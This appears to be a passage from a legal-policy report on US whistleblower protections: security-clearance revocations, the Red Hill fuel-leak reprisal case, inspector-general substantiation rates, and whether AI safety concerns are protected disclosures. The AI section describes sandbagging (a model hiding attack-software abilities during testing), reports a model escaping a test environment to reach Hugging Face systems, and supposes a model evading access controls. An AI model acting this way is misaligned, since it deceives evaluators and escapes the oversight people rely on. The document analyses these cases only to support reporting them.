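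*Egan* makes Zaid's case harder because it traces the power over clearances to the President. The individual review that Zaid did not receive comes largely from executive orders, and the government can argue that a President need not follow them when he acts himself. Zaid's First Amendment claim also depends on Trump's motive, and Katsas listed motive among the things that a court cannot examine in a clearance case. Ali answered that *Lee* concerned the motive behind an actual assessment of a person, and that nobody had assessed Zaid. Ali's reading seems better, since Katsas expressly left *Greenberg* standing, but *Lee* contains enough broad language for a court to reject that reading.

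Civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, also support Zaid. According to the Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), they argue in their brief that retaliatory revocations would scare lawyers away from politically sensitive cases and make it harder for clients to find counsel.

The court had apparently still not ruled on November 19, when Paul Clement, who represents the law firms, said he could imagine the government going to the Supreme Court, particularly if the panel divided (Simson (2026), in *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*). If the government wins, a President could order agencies to revoke a named whistleblower's clearance, and no court could stop it. An inspector general could still investigate the revocation as a reprisal, but would then have to recommend that an agency head reconsider the President's decision.

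### What Congress could authorize

Whistleblower advocates have asked Congress to let courts review clearance decisions that employees say are reprisals. *Egan* leaves room for such a law by excepting cases in which Congress "specifically has provided otherwise". Kambli also named a change in the law, along with impeachment and elections, as a remedy for an abusive revocation.

Congress has restricted clearance decisions but has not tried to make them reviewable in court. Katsas wrote in *Lee* that Congress had attempted neither, but this overlooks the 2014 law that forbids agencies to revoke a clearance because of a protected disclosure. Lee had not brought a claim under that law, so the court had no need to discuss it. A whistleblower could argue that *Lee* does not apply where Congress has restricted the President's discretion in this way. The government would reply that the same law excludes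 judicial review, so it is hard to read as permission to sue.

A clearer statute would have to repeal that exclusion. It could also let a judge award back pay and damages for a reprisal while leaving the agency to decide whether to restore the clearance. This would address much of the government's concern about risk, because no one would get access to secrets over the agency's objection. Some concern would remain, because the judge would still have to decide whether the agency would have revoked the clearance anyway, and might need to see classified evidence to do so.

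The executive branch might also argue, as it did when Congress tried to authorize classified disclosures in the 1990s, that even a clear statute would intrude on the President's constitutional power. *Egan* and *Lee* both suggest that Congress has some power in this area, but neither court had to decide how much. The new Congress could pass such a bill in 2027, but it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

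## A Navy officer's fuel-leak complaint and how often reprisal claims are upheld

In 2021, Navy Lieutenant Commander Shannon Bencs complained that her commanders had punished her for reporting safety problems at a fuel depot in Hawaii. The Pentagon's IG took almost four years to send her its findings, which went against her. Most reprisal claims fail. The Pentagon IG closed nine reprisal investigations between April and September 2025 and upheld one claim. In the next six months, the ICIG completed six and upheld part of one. Upheld claims are a far smaller share of complaints than of completed investigations, and neither share measures how many of the rejected claims were true.

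### Bencs's warnings about the Red Hill depot

Red Hill was the US military's largest fuel depot, a Navy storage complex built above an aquifer that supplies drinking water. Bencs became its fuels director in May 2020, when it held 100 million gallons of fuel. She soon discovered that the fire suppression system was essentially turned off, according to Civil Beat's *Red Hill Whistleblower Details How Her Warnings Were Ignored* (2024). Officials had removed the firefighting foam because they feared a foam leak could contaminate the aquifer. The new $54 million system had never fully worked, according to Civil Beat's *Red Hill’s Fuel Director Raised An Alarm Before Pipes Leaked* (2023).

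The law lets service members report specific dangers to public safety, and a huge fuel store without working fire protection is one. This is true even though the officials had a real hazard in mind when they removed the foam, and a commander might therefore have called the dispute a difference of opinion about which risk to accept.

Bencs says that when she spoke up, her superiors took away her responsibilities and told her to report to her own deputy. She complained to the Navy's IG in late February 2021. That May, about 20,000 gallons of fuel leaked from a Red Hill pipeline, and within days the Navy formally removed her from her post. In November, fuel from the depot contaminated a well that supplied 90,000 people at Joint Base Pearl Harbor-Hickam, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2024). About 6,000 people had nausea, headaches, rashes and other symptoms (Ziezulewicz, 2022, *Multiple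 errors led to fuel leak in Pearl Harbor water, Navy says*). An after-incident report indicated that Bencs had been the depot's last fuel expert. By late 2024 she was a supply officer at a Marine Corps base.

### What section 1034 offers a service member

Nothing Bencs reported was secret, so she did not have to find someone authorized to hear it. Her case therefore tests only the protection against reprisal under the military whistleblower statute, section 1034 of title 10.

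The section protects a service member's lawful communication to a member of Congress or an IG, whatever its subject. It protects a report to the chain of command only if the service member reasonably believes the report is evidence of listed kinds of wrongdoing, such as a violation of law, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. This distinction mattered for Bencs because, by her account, she lost responsibilities before she went to the Navy's IG, so that part of her claim had to rest on her earlier warnings to her superiors.

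Besides dismissal, reprisal under section 1034 includes giving whistleblowers duties inconsistent with their rank or opening an investigation to punish them. Losing an occasional assignment can also lead to a claim. In December 2025, the Pentagon IG published a report on an Army Reserve colonel's allegation that another colonel and a civilian employee had relieved the complainant of support duties at an Army War College seminar because of communications with members of Congress, according to DoD Office of Inspector General (2026).

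The investigator must come from outside the immediate chain of command of both the complainant and the accused, whether the service's own IG or the Pentagon's handles the case. The secretary of the service then decides on a remedy, and a board for correcting military records can remove an unfair performance report.

The secretary's 30-day limit starts only when the IG reports, and the IG has no deadline for finishing. The IG only has to send a notice every 180 days with the case's status and an estimated end date. An investigation can therefore last four years without missing a deadline, while the service the officer has accused continues to give her assignments and write her performance reports.

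### The findings on Bencs's claim

The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military, describes a 64-page report of preliminary findings that Bencs received on February 13, 2025. The IG found that her commanding officer had a motive to retaliate. He had known about several of her reports, including those about fuel leaking into Pearl Harbor and the disabled fire system.

But the IG did not find that her superiors had acted on that motive. Their actions included giving her unfavorable performance reviews, called fitness reports in the Navy, and putting her on travel orders. The IG concluded that these actions either had not harmed her career or were related to her job performance rather than her warnings.

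The conclusion about harm is hard to accept for the fitness reports, because the Navy uses them to decide whom to promote. The explanation based on performance could be right, since an officer can be correct about a safety hazard and still do other parts of the job badly. But it depends on the judgment of superiors who the IG thought had a reason to resent her. The Navy's separate inquiry into the leak had also faulted officers named in the reprisal report. That is a reason to want someone else to confirm their opinion of her work, though it is not evidence that they retaliated.

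Bencs told The War Horse that the findings were "like a kick in the gut" and that she had expected the IG to protect the Navy. She said her interviews with investigators had felt adversarial, as if they were looking for inconsistencies. Investigators have to test a complainant's story, and she could not know whether they had questioned her commanders as hard. She planned to respond with witness statements.

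### Orders to stay silent

Section 1034 also forbids anyone to restrict a service member from lawfully communicating with a member of Congress or an IG. Such restriction is a separate offense from reprisal, and the Pentagon IG has upheld allegations of it in two cases from Hawaii.

In one, a Navy captain at the Pearl Harbor supply center gave a lieutenant commander a letter of instruction to "not communicate" with "other entities" on certain matters. The letter did not make clear that Congress and IGs were exempt. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers April to September 2025, counts it as an unlawful restriction. The report does not name either officer, but the junior one held the same rank as Bencs and served at the same command. If she was the officer, the IG first found in its preliminary report that nobody had punished her for speaking,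 then decided that a superior had illegally restricted her communications.

Those two results can be consistent, because to prove a restriction the IG only needs to show that the words would have stopped a reasonable service member from communicating. It does not have to show why the officer used them or whether they damaged anyone's career.

The other case concerned an Army major at Special Operations Command Pacific, whom Civil Beat's *Investigator* (2025) identifies as Mandy Feindt. She, her husband and their two children had become ill after drinking the contaminated water. While on leave, she met publicly with members of Congress to discuss the leak's effects on families, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Summary Report of Whistleblower Restriction Investigation* (2025). An Air Force colonel spoke to her about it soon after she returned. The IG concluded that his words,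 combined with his rank and dismissive manner, would have deterred a reasonable officer from continuing to contact Congress.

Feindt complained in February 2022 and the IG's summary appeared in June 2025, so a dispute largely about one conversation took three years and four months. An order to stay silent can have its effect much sooner, because Congress may finish debating the subject before an IG decides that the service member was free to talk about it.

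### How the denominator changes the rate

The Pentagon IG's figures for April to September 2025 cover cases that its own whistleblower reprisal directorate closed, including those of civilians and contractors' employees as well as service members. In one claim that failed, an Army colonel who had reported abuse of authority and harassment alleged that a lieutenant general retaliated with an investigation and a reprimand.

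The figures from the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG) come from its semiannual report and cover October 2025 to March 2026. The one claim that partly succeeded came from an ODNI employee, who alleged that the office had not paid for some work and had twice refused a promotion because of a protected disclosure. The ICIG sent the matter to ODNI's chief operating officer with one recommendation.

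| Office | Claims upheld | Counted against | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon IG | 1 | 9 completed reprisal investigations | 11% |
| Pentagon IG | 2 | 4 completed restriction investigations | 50% |
| Pentagon IG | 3 | 13 completed investigations of either kind | 23% |
| ICIG | 1, in part | 6 completed reprisal investigations | 17% |
| ICIG | 1, in part | 318 new complaints on all subjects | 0.3% |
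| ICIG | 1, in part | 1,177 new hotline contacts | 0.08% |

The ICIG's own numbers can be used to claim that it upholds one claim in six or one in 318. The second figure is more misleading, because most of the 318 complaints were not about reprisal. Members of the public made 101 of them, and others came from people who work for the Postal Service or the Department of Energy. About half of the 318 were still open at the end of the period, so they could not yet have produced a finding. The ODNI employee's case has a 2024 number and belongs to an earlier group of complaints.

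The defender's figure also has problems, because it leaves out every claim that the office rejected without a full investigation and counts a partial finding as a success. The ICIG's own summary does not count a partial finding as substantiated. It lists two substantiated cases among the 11 investigations of all kinds that the office completed, one about fraudulent professional certificates and one about an employee who promoted a private business on a Top Secret computer system. By that method, the office upheld no reprisal claims.

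The best-known substantiation rate per reprisal complaint is lower than either office's rate per investigation. Ryan Sweazey, a retired Air Force officer who founded the Walk the Talk Foundation to campaign for changes to the military IG system, told The War Horse, citing a 2020 Congressional Research Service report, that IGs substantiate 2.4 percent of cases. Suppose 1,000 people complain and an IG upholds 24 of their claims. If the IG fully investigated 200 of the complaints, the rate per investigation is 12 percent, and if it investigated only 100, the rate is 24 percent. An IG can therefore double its rate per investigation by dismissing more complaints at the start, even if it upholds the same number of claims.

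The samples are also tiny. One success in nine is statistically compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from under 1 percent to nearly 50 percent. The ICIG's six cases provide less evidence than six independent cases would, because two CIA employees appear to have made the same allegations, and both lost. Later Pentagon figures do not help much. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), issued under the Pentagon's newer name, the Department of War, lists 15 completed administrative investigations for October 2025 to March 2026, but that total combines reprisal and restriction cases with ordinary misconduct by senior officials.

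### Waiting times at the intelligence agencies

Four of the ICIG's six completed reprisal cases have 2023 case numbers, which suggests that those complainants, all of whom lost, waited about two years or longer for a decision.

The external review panels, which can examine a claim after an agency's own process has ended, also have a backlog. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the ICIG received five new requests for a panel and closed three. Another 28 were under evaluation. At that pace, the office would need more than four and a half years to clear the existing requests, even with no new ones. The 270-day limit on a panel's work does not cover this wait.

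In February 2026, Christopher Fox, the ICIG, moved the panel program from his investigators to his lawyers, partly to speed it up. The lawyers say a panel considers whether the original decision was a "clear error" that might justify a different result. An employee could therefore wait years for a review and then lose because the agency's decision was debatable but not clearly wrong.

Meanwhile, complaints to the ICIG's hotline rose from 116 in the first half of fiscal 2023 to 318 in the first half of fiscal 2026. Only 14 of the latest complaints came from the CIA and 17 from the NSA, compared with 111 from ODNI, where the ICIG's office is located. CIA and NSA staff have their own agencies' IGs, so the low numbers do not necessarily mean that they are satisfied or afraid. But with so few complaints from them, the ICIG's statistics provide little information about reprisal at the largest agencies.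 Since 2019 the law has required a system that notifies the ICIG of relevant whistleblower complaints made to those other IGs, but the current system consists of reports that a few participating offices compile by hand.

### What a low rate could mean

Sweazey said of the 2.4 percent figure that the system tells the other 97.6 percent, "No, you're liars or you're wrong". That is unfair to the investigators in one respect, because a claim is unsubstantiated when the evidence did not establish it, and the complainant may still have been honest and even right.

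Two agencies that each uphold five of 100 reprisal claims would publish the same rate, even if managers retaliated in five cases at the first agency and 50 at the second. The IG would have caught every case of retaliation at the first agency but only a tenth of them at the second. Employees would have good reason to be frightened only at the second agency.

Weak claims probably account for part of the low rate of upheld claims. Filing is easy, and an employee who expects to be disciplined for poor work has an incentive to describe the discipline as reprisal. Some employees also sincerely believe they were punished for a disclosure when the two were unrelated.

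Some claims also fail because the legal tests are strict. Bencs proved that she had made reports, that her commander knew about them and that he had a motive, but she still lost. In the case of the UFO complainant whose records The Black Vault obtained, the Pentagon IG defined clearance reprisal so narrowly that it excluded losing access to secret programs. Better investigators might have reached the same result in cases like these, and only changing the test would help.

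Poor investigations would produce the same statistics. Over three or four years, memories fade, witnesses leave and managers have time to construct a reason for what they did. Sweazey, who was the IG for an air wing from 2013 to 2016, says he received three business days of training before he began overseeing investigations that could end careers. He later alleged reprisal himself after reporting discrimination and hostility at the Defense Intelligence Agency, so he is not a neutral witness, but three days is very little training for judging somebody's motives.

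Settlements also lower the share of claims that are substantiated. An agency that fears losing may offer a whistleblower a transfer or back pay, and the whistleblower may then drop the complaint. That complaint would not count as substantiated, even though the whistleblower obtained a remedy.

A review of closed files could help distinguish between these explanations. Outside investigators with the necessary clearances would take a random sample, including complaints that an IG dismissed without investigation, and decide each case again. If they rarely disagreed with the IG, weak claims would be the most likely cause of the low rate. If they accepted the IG's facts but found that many claims failed on the same legal requirement, Congress could reconsider that requirement. Missing records and witnesses whom nobody interviewed would suggest that poor investigations contributed to the low rate.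 Agencies would also have to report how many employees withdrew a complaint in exchange for something.

The external panels already do a little of this work, but they see only cases in which people appealed after an IG rejected their claims, and the ICIG chooses which appeals they hear. A high reversal rate among so few cases would not show how often IGs err in general.

Even a perfectly accurate rate of upheld reprisal claims would not measure the risk of reporting wrongdoing, because it excludes people who never file a claim. Some of them had managers who thanked them for the report, and others lost their jobs and gave up. Measuring the risk would require following a group of whistleblowers from their first report and recording what happened to each.

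### What happens after an IG upholds a claim

In October 2024, the DoD Inspector General upheld a claim that an official of the Navy Cyberwarfare Development Group at Fort Meade, Maryland, had recommended revoking the complainant's eligibility for classified information in reprisal for protected disclosures. Since *Egan*, courts usually refuse to examine the motive behind a clearance decision. An IG can examine it, which makes an IG investigation especially valuable to people in secret programs.

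But an upheld claim does not end the matter. The Pentagon IG's report for April to September 2025 gives the status of six cases in which it had found reprisal or restriction:

| Where | Finding | Response by autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Honeywell, Minneapolis | Reprisal | Under review by the Air Force |
| L.C. Industries, Vicksburg, Mississippi | Reprisal | On hold because of litigation |
| Hanscom Air Force Base, Massachusetts | Reprisal | Under review by a Pentagon office |
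| Georgia Army National Guard | Restriction | Army closed the case without acting against the accused |
| Special Operations Command Pacific, Hawaii | Restriction | Pending |
| Navy supply center, Pearl Harbor | Restriction | Pending |

Some of these findings were only months old, and accused officials deserve a chance to respond before their superiors punish them. Still, the only closed case ended with no action against the person responsible. The Army did not have to accept the IG's recommendation, and the IG's report does not explain the Army's decision. The soldiers in that unit, a military intelligence company, could reasonably conclude that an officer who tells them not to contact Congress risks very little.

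### The independence of the Pentagon's IG

Bencs and Sweazey want the military's IGs taken out of the Defense Department's control. The Walk the Talk Foundation has drafted an executive order and legislation that would create an independent defense IG who would not rely on investigators appointed by military commands. The proposals would also require more training, set deadlines for finishing investigations and speed up the release of investigation records.

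The proposal fits complaints that a command's own IG handles, because that IG works for the commander whose unit may be at fault. It fits Bencs's case less well, because the Pentagon's IG, who is outside the Navy, investigated her claim and still took almost four years. A deadline would have helped her more, provided the office had enough investigators to meet it. With too few investigators, a deadline would encourage an IG to close difficult cases early, and the rate of upheld claims might fall further.

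During his 2024 campaign, Donald Trump promised to make every IG's office independent of the department it oversees and physically separate from it. After he dismissed the Pentagon's IG and many others in January 2025, Sweazey told The War Horse that he had "guarded optimism" that the removals were a first step. Joe Spielberger of POGO, a watchdog group, thought the firings were partisan and would make whistleblowers more afraid. Nothing since then has supported Sweazey's hope. The President's ability to dismiss IGs without notice makes them less independent of the White House, even if it may make them more independent of the generals.

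IGs in Cabinet departments are also completing fewer audits and investigations as their staffs shrink, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). But the Pentagon IG has so far completed administrative investigations at about the same rate, with 16 in one half-year and 15 in the next.

On September 30, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told an assembly of generals and admirals that he was overhauling the complaint system. He promised an end to frivolous, anonymous and repeated complaints, and argued that people were using the system as a weapon and putting officers' careers on hold during long investigations. Bencs shares his concern about delay, since slow investigations hurt innocent commanders as well as whistleblowers. Quicker screening could help both, if screeners can tell a frivolous complaint from one that merely lacks evidence when it is filed.

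A ban on anonymous complaints would have little direct effect on reprisal claims, because an IG cannot investigate a punishment without knowing who received it. It would affect the original reports of wrongdoing, because people who now report anonymously would have to identify themselves or stay silent. Advocates for whistleblowers object to that choice, and the Pentagon IG's own cases support them. The Pentagon IG received three anonymous complaints about Major General Antonio Aguto, who had commanded the US group that coordinated military aid to Ukraine. It took up the case in June 2024, within two weeks of receiving the last complaint.

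## Whether an AI safety concern counts as a protected disclosure

Shannon Bencs lost her reprisal claim even though it involved an obvious danger to the public, a fuel depot without working fire protection. An employee who thinks a secret AI system is unsafe may have trouble even showing that the law protects the concern. The whistleblower statutes cover broken laws, mismanagement and specific dangers, but many worries about AI involve risks that no law addresses and that experts still dispute. The clearest case for protection is a report of a false statement to Congress about an AI system used in intelligence work, and the weakest is an objection to an official's lawful decision to accept known risks. No published ruling appears to have applied the statutes to an AI system, so the answers have to come from the statutes' wording and from rulings on other subjects.

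### Which AI work is secret

In May 2026, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI systems on highly classified military networks for "lawful operational use", according to *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026). The companies are Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX, Oracle and the startup Reflection. The NSA and Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, also set up a joint task force to bring the most advanced models into Pentagon work.

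Running a commercial model on a classified network does not make everything about the model classified. A record of the model analyzing intercepted messages would be classified, but its developer's training method is a company secret rather than classified information. An engineer who finds a fault that also appears in the commercial version may be able to describe it without classified detail, and could then lawfully tell many more people.

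The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a person reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act does not mention dangers that don't involve a violation of law, and it does not authorize anyone to reveal classified information.

The status of the government's own testing is less clear. In June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order told the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished the testing framework by the beginning of August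 but had not published it in September. Neither the administration nor the companies have to release results or say whether they took part.

CBS News calls the framework confidential, which does not necessarily mean classified. The difference matters to civil servants outside the intelligence agencies. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), an air marshal had told a reporter that his agency was cutting security missions. The Supreme Court held that the law did not "specifically" prohibit his disclosure, because the information was secret under a regulation rather than a statute. By that reasoning, a Commerce Department employee who revealed an unclassified testing rule to expose wrongdoing would not lose protection just because the White House wanted to keep the rule private. Revealing data supplied by a developer would be riskier, since a criminal statute forbids officials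 to release companies' trade secrets without legal authority.

The Commerce Department's testing center has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that its findings could be altered or muted, though their fear is not evidence that any have been. A growing share of AI oversight may also become classified. Trump chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead his new Super Intelligence Force, and Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that such appointments present model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy.

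### How the statutes treat disputed risks

A ruling in an ordinary civil-service case suggests how an investigator might approach a dispute about AI. In *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Merit Systems Protection Board, held that a lawful policy amounts to gross mismanagement only if it is an error so serious that it is not "debatable among reasonable people". Few current disputes about AI safety would meet that test.

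The same court set an easier test for a "substantial and specific danger" in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). It asked how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, had warned that a shortage of officers was endangering the public, and she eventually won her job back. Staffing levels are a policy matter, but section 2302 still protects an employee who reasonably believes that a policy creates such a danger.

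Neither ruling binds an IG deciding an intelligence employee's claim under section 3234. That section describes danger in the same words as the statute interpreted in *Chambers*, so *Chambers* is probably a good guide. *White* may be too strict, because section 3234 requires only "mismanagement". The definition of an urgent concern is harder to satisfy in one respect, because it excludes differences of opinion about public policy and has no exception for dangerous policies.

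On this reading, the statutes would apply to four common AI concerns roughly as follows:

| Concern | Violation of a law or rule | Mismanagement | Substantial and specific danger | Serious deficiency in an intelligence activity | Risk of dismissal as a policy dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model hides abilities during testing | Not by itself | If managers ignore good evidence of it | If the hidden ability could soon cause serious harm | Probably, if intelligence work depends on the tests | Moderate |
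| Someone alters a test result before fielding | Probably | Yes | Depends on what the result concealed | Yes, if the system does intelligence work | Low |
| A deployment breaks a written Defense Department rule | Yes, unless an official waived the rule | Possibly | Depends on the rule | Only if the system does intelligence work | Low if the rule is precise |
| An employee believes the whole program is too dangerous | No | Unlikely | Too general | Unlikely | High |

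### A model that hides abilities during testing

Some AI models perform worse on tests than they can elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. A tester at an intelligence agency might find that a model fails to write attack software when the request looks like an exam, but succeeds when the same request looks like routine work.

The model cannot break a law or mismanage a program, since those categories concern what people do. Her first report would therefore have to rely on "danger" and "deficiency," which do not require anyone to be at fault. Her case is much better if the agency plans to connect the model to live systems next week than if the model runs on an isolated machine, where harm is unlikely.

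She could also point to a real incident. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a 2026 cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agency would now find it harder to dismiss a concern about escape as speculation, although she would still need evidence about her own agency's model.

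If her managers ignored the finding, she could also report mismanagement. They might answer that nobody agrees on how to test these systems. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, act in the real world. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made while booking it. Without an accepted standard, a complaint that the agency should have tested more looks like a professional disagreement. She would have a much stronger complaint if managers had the tester's results and did not read them.

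### An altered test result and a false statement to Congress

Changing a test result is easier to classify as wrongdoing. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give the government false information about a material fact. A contractor that told the Defense Department its model had failed two safety tests, when it had failed 20, could have committed that crime and perhaps defrauded the department.

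The same false number in a press release might break no law. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that adds weak safeguards to a model capable of planning devastating cyberattacks, releases it and publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether this would be illegal. An engineer on a government contract is therefore in a better position if she can show that the false result went to the agency.

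Someone may have an innocent reason to change a score, such as a faulty question or a scoring error. The whistleblower does not have to rule all of these out, since a reasonable belief is enough, but she should know who changed the result and what the original was. The Trailblazer complainants also alleged that the NSA had modified or suppressed studies, and the Pentagon IG's auditors took up their complaint.

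If an official repeats the altered result to a congressional committee, the employee has the clearest AI case under the statutes. A false statement to Congress is itself an urgent concern, so the employee would not need to prove that the model is dangerous. An IG could compare the test report with the testimony without resolving a technical dispute, and the exclusion for policy disagreements does not apply to false statements.

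The false statement, however, must concern a material fact about an intelligence activity. An official misstates such a fact by telling a committee that a model wrongly flags 2 percent of Americans' messages when tests found 20 percent. A statement that the model will probably improve is an opinion, even if the engineers think the prediction is absurd.

### A deployment that breaks a written rule

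The Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires these weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review certain systems before development and again before fielding.

A missing review would be a strong basis for a disclosure because an investigator can check whether the review took place. An argument that operators had too little control would be a weaker basis, since the directive leaves room to disagree about how much control is appropriate.

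A department directive should count as a "rule" under sections 2302 and 3234, both of which protect reports that someone violated a law, rule or regulation. In *MacLean*, the Supreme Court treated that phrase as broader than "law" alone. The urgent-concern definition mentions a violation of "law or Executive order" but not of a rule, so a complaint about a breach of a directive might have to describe it as a serious problem or deficiency instead. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 defense act includes provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. A complaint about a breach of those provisions avoids this difficulty, because a breach of a statute is plainly a violation of law.

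Officials can also change or waive a rule. The 2023 directive lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The memorandum also told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and replaced a Biden-era directive centered on civil rights and privacy safeguards. An employee would have to check which version was in force when the deployment happened, because something that broke a rule in May could be a lawful policy choice by October.

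The companies' agreements for classified networks may not help a whistleblower much. Before the deals were final, more than 600 Google employees objected that the broad contract language left few enforceable limits. The phrase "lawful operational use" appears to rule out illegal uses, but a company's own engineers could still consider a lawful use reckless.

### A belief that the whole program is too dangerous

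According to CBS News, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that AI developers sincerely think AI could kill everyone before the decade is over. If an employee of a classified project said only this to an IG, the law would probably not protect the report. The report would describe an enormous harm but not which system could cause it, how, or what the agency did wrong. Under the *Chambers* test, the seriousness of the harm counts, but the harm must also be reasonably likely and not too remote.

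The same employee could report more specifically that a particular model twice got around its access controls last week, that it can reach the agency's live network, and that managers plan to remove the remaining restrictions on Friday. An IG could investigate each of those statements. The employee might be motivated by the same general fear of AI, but the motive for a disclosure does not disqualify it.

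This requirement is a problem for people who worry about the most capable systems, because they often fear behavior that nobody has seen yet. By the time they can describe the danger precisely, it may be too late to prevent it. But if every prediction of disaster were protected, agencies could hardly distinguish whistleblowers from employees whose views had been overruled.

A lawful but risky decision is the hardest to report. For example, an agency head might read an accurate report that a model fails one time in 50, get every required approval, and field the model because a rival country has a similar system. An employee who thinks this is a terrible mistake cannot point to a broken rule or a false statement. Under *White*, the decision would be gross mismanagement only if no reasonable person could defend it. Her best argument would be that one failure in 50 creates a substantial and specific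 danger, but whether it does depends on what the model controls. A failure rate that is tolerable in a translation tool could be a serious danger in software that runs a power station.

### Weapons programs and intelligence activities

The urgent-concern procedure applies only to intelligence activities. If the Army uses an AI model to steer a missile, neither a serious deficiency in the model nor a false statement to Congress about the missile qualifies, even though the work may be just as secret as intelligence work. An employee could still report the false statement to the Pentagon's IG as a possible crime, but the report would not have to reach the intelligence committees within a fixed number of days.

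Many AI systems will be hard to classify as either intelligence or military. On a joint NSA and Cyber Command project, a model might sort intercepted messages and then suggest which computers to attack. Sorting the messages is an intelligence activity, but the attack looks more like a military operation. An employee who wanted to use the urgent-concern procedure to report a fault in the model would do better to explain how it affects the sorting.

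It is similarly unclear whether government testing of commercial models counts as an "intelligence activity." The NSA is an intelligence agency, but it also defends government computer systems, and testing a company's model for cyber risks could belong to that defensive work. The Justice Department read the phrase narrowly in 2019. The ICIG now has sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, so the answer would depend largely on how broadly the ICIG reads "intelligence activity."

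The reprisal statutes do not have this restriction. Section 3234 protects an intelligence employee who reports a danger from a weapon to a permitted recipient, and section 2302 protects an Army civilian who does the same.

However, "public health or safety" is hard to apply to weapons, which are designed to cause harm. The phrase easily covers the danger from a missile that might hit a town near its test range in the United States. It is less clear whether "the public" includes foreign civilians whom a targeting model misidentifies. A model flaw that might reveal war plans to an enemy threatens national security, but not obviously public safety.

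### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bipartisan bill would define reportable dangers to include those to national security, at least for private employers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues, would forbid reprisal for reporting an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. A violation is either a breach of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

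The words about responding could let a company argue that an engineer who reports a danger to her manager on the day she discovers it has reported no violation, because the company has not yet failed to respond. A court would probably try to protect her anyway, since the bill is meant to encourage such reports.

The original bill covers current and former employees and individual independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version, an amendment to the annual defense bill, with extending protection to contractors. People covered by the bill can report to a supervisor or another person at the company who can address the problem, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress.

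The remedies would be much stronger than those in section 3234. A worker would complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court, with a jury, if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful worker would get the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The worker would have only 90 days to complain to the department, because complaints would follow the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill would allow six years to file a claim, but that limit applies to the lawsuit, so someone who relied on it could miss the 90-day deadline and lose the claim.

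### How far the bill would reach classified work

The bill does not mention classified information. Among people working on secret projects, it would mainly protect employees of AI companies. It probably would not protect government staff, because it defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce, and courts usually presume that "person" does not include the federal government.

An engineer at one of the eight companies on the Pentagon's classified networks would face other obstacles. The bill protects only a "lawful act", so she could not safely give secret test results to her own senator, even though any member of Congress is a permitted recipient. The bill's list of recipients also omits IGs, who usually receive disclosures about secret programs. Some IGs might count as law enforcement agencies, but the ICIG, who has asked Congress for law enforcement powers, would have a weaker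 claim. The engineer would still have the older protections for reports to an IG, but these offer weaker remedies.

The bill would also prevent employees from signing away the rights it grants in a nondisclosure agreement. That would help against a company's secrecy agreement, but it would not cancel the duty to protect classified information, which also comes from criminal law. And if the government revoked her clearance, the company could argue that it had to remove her from the project. Since *Egan*, courts have been reluctant to review the government's reasons for revoking a clearance.

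The bill would help most if she could describe the danger without using classified information. The trade secrets that now keep many engineers quiet would then matter less.

### The attempt at passage and the arguments

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can stop by objecting. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, though Grassley's may not have been one of them.

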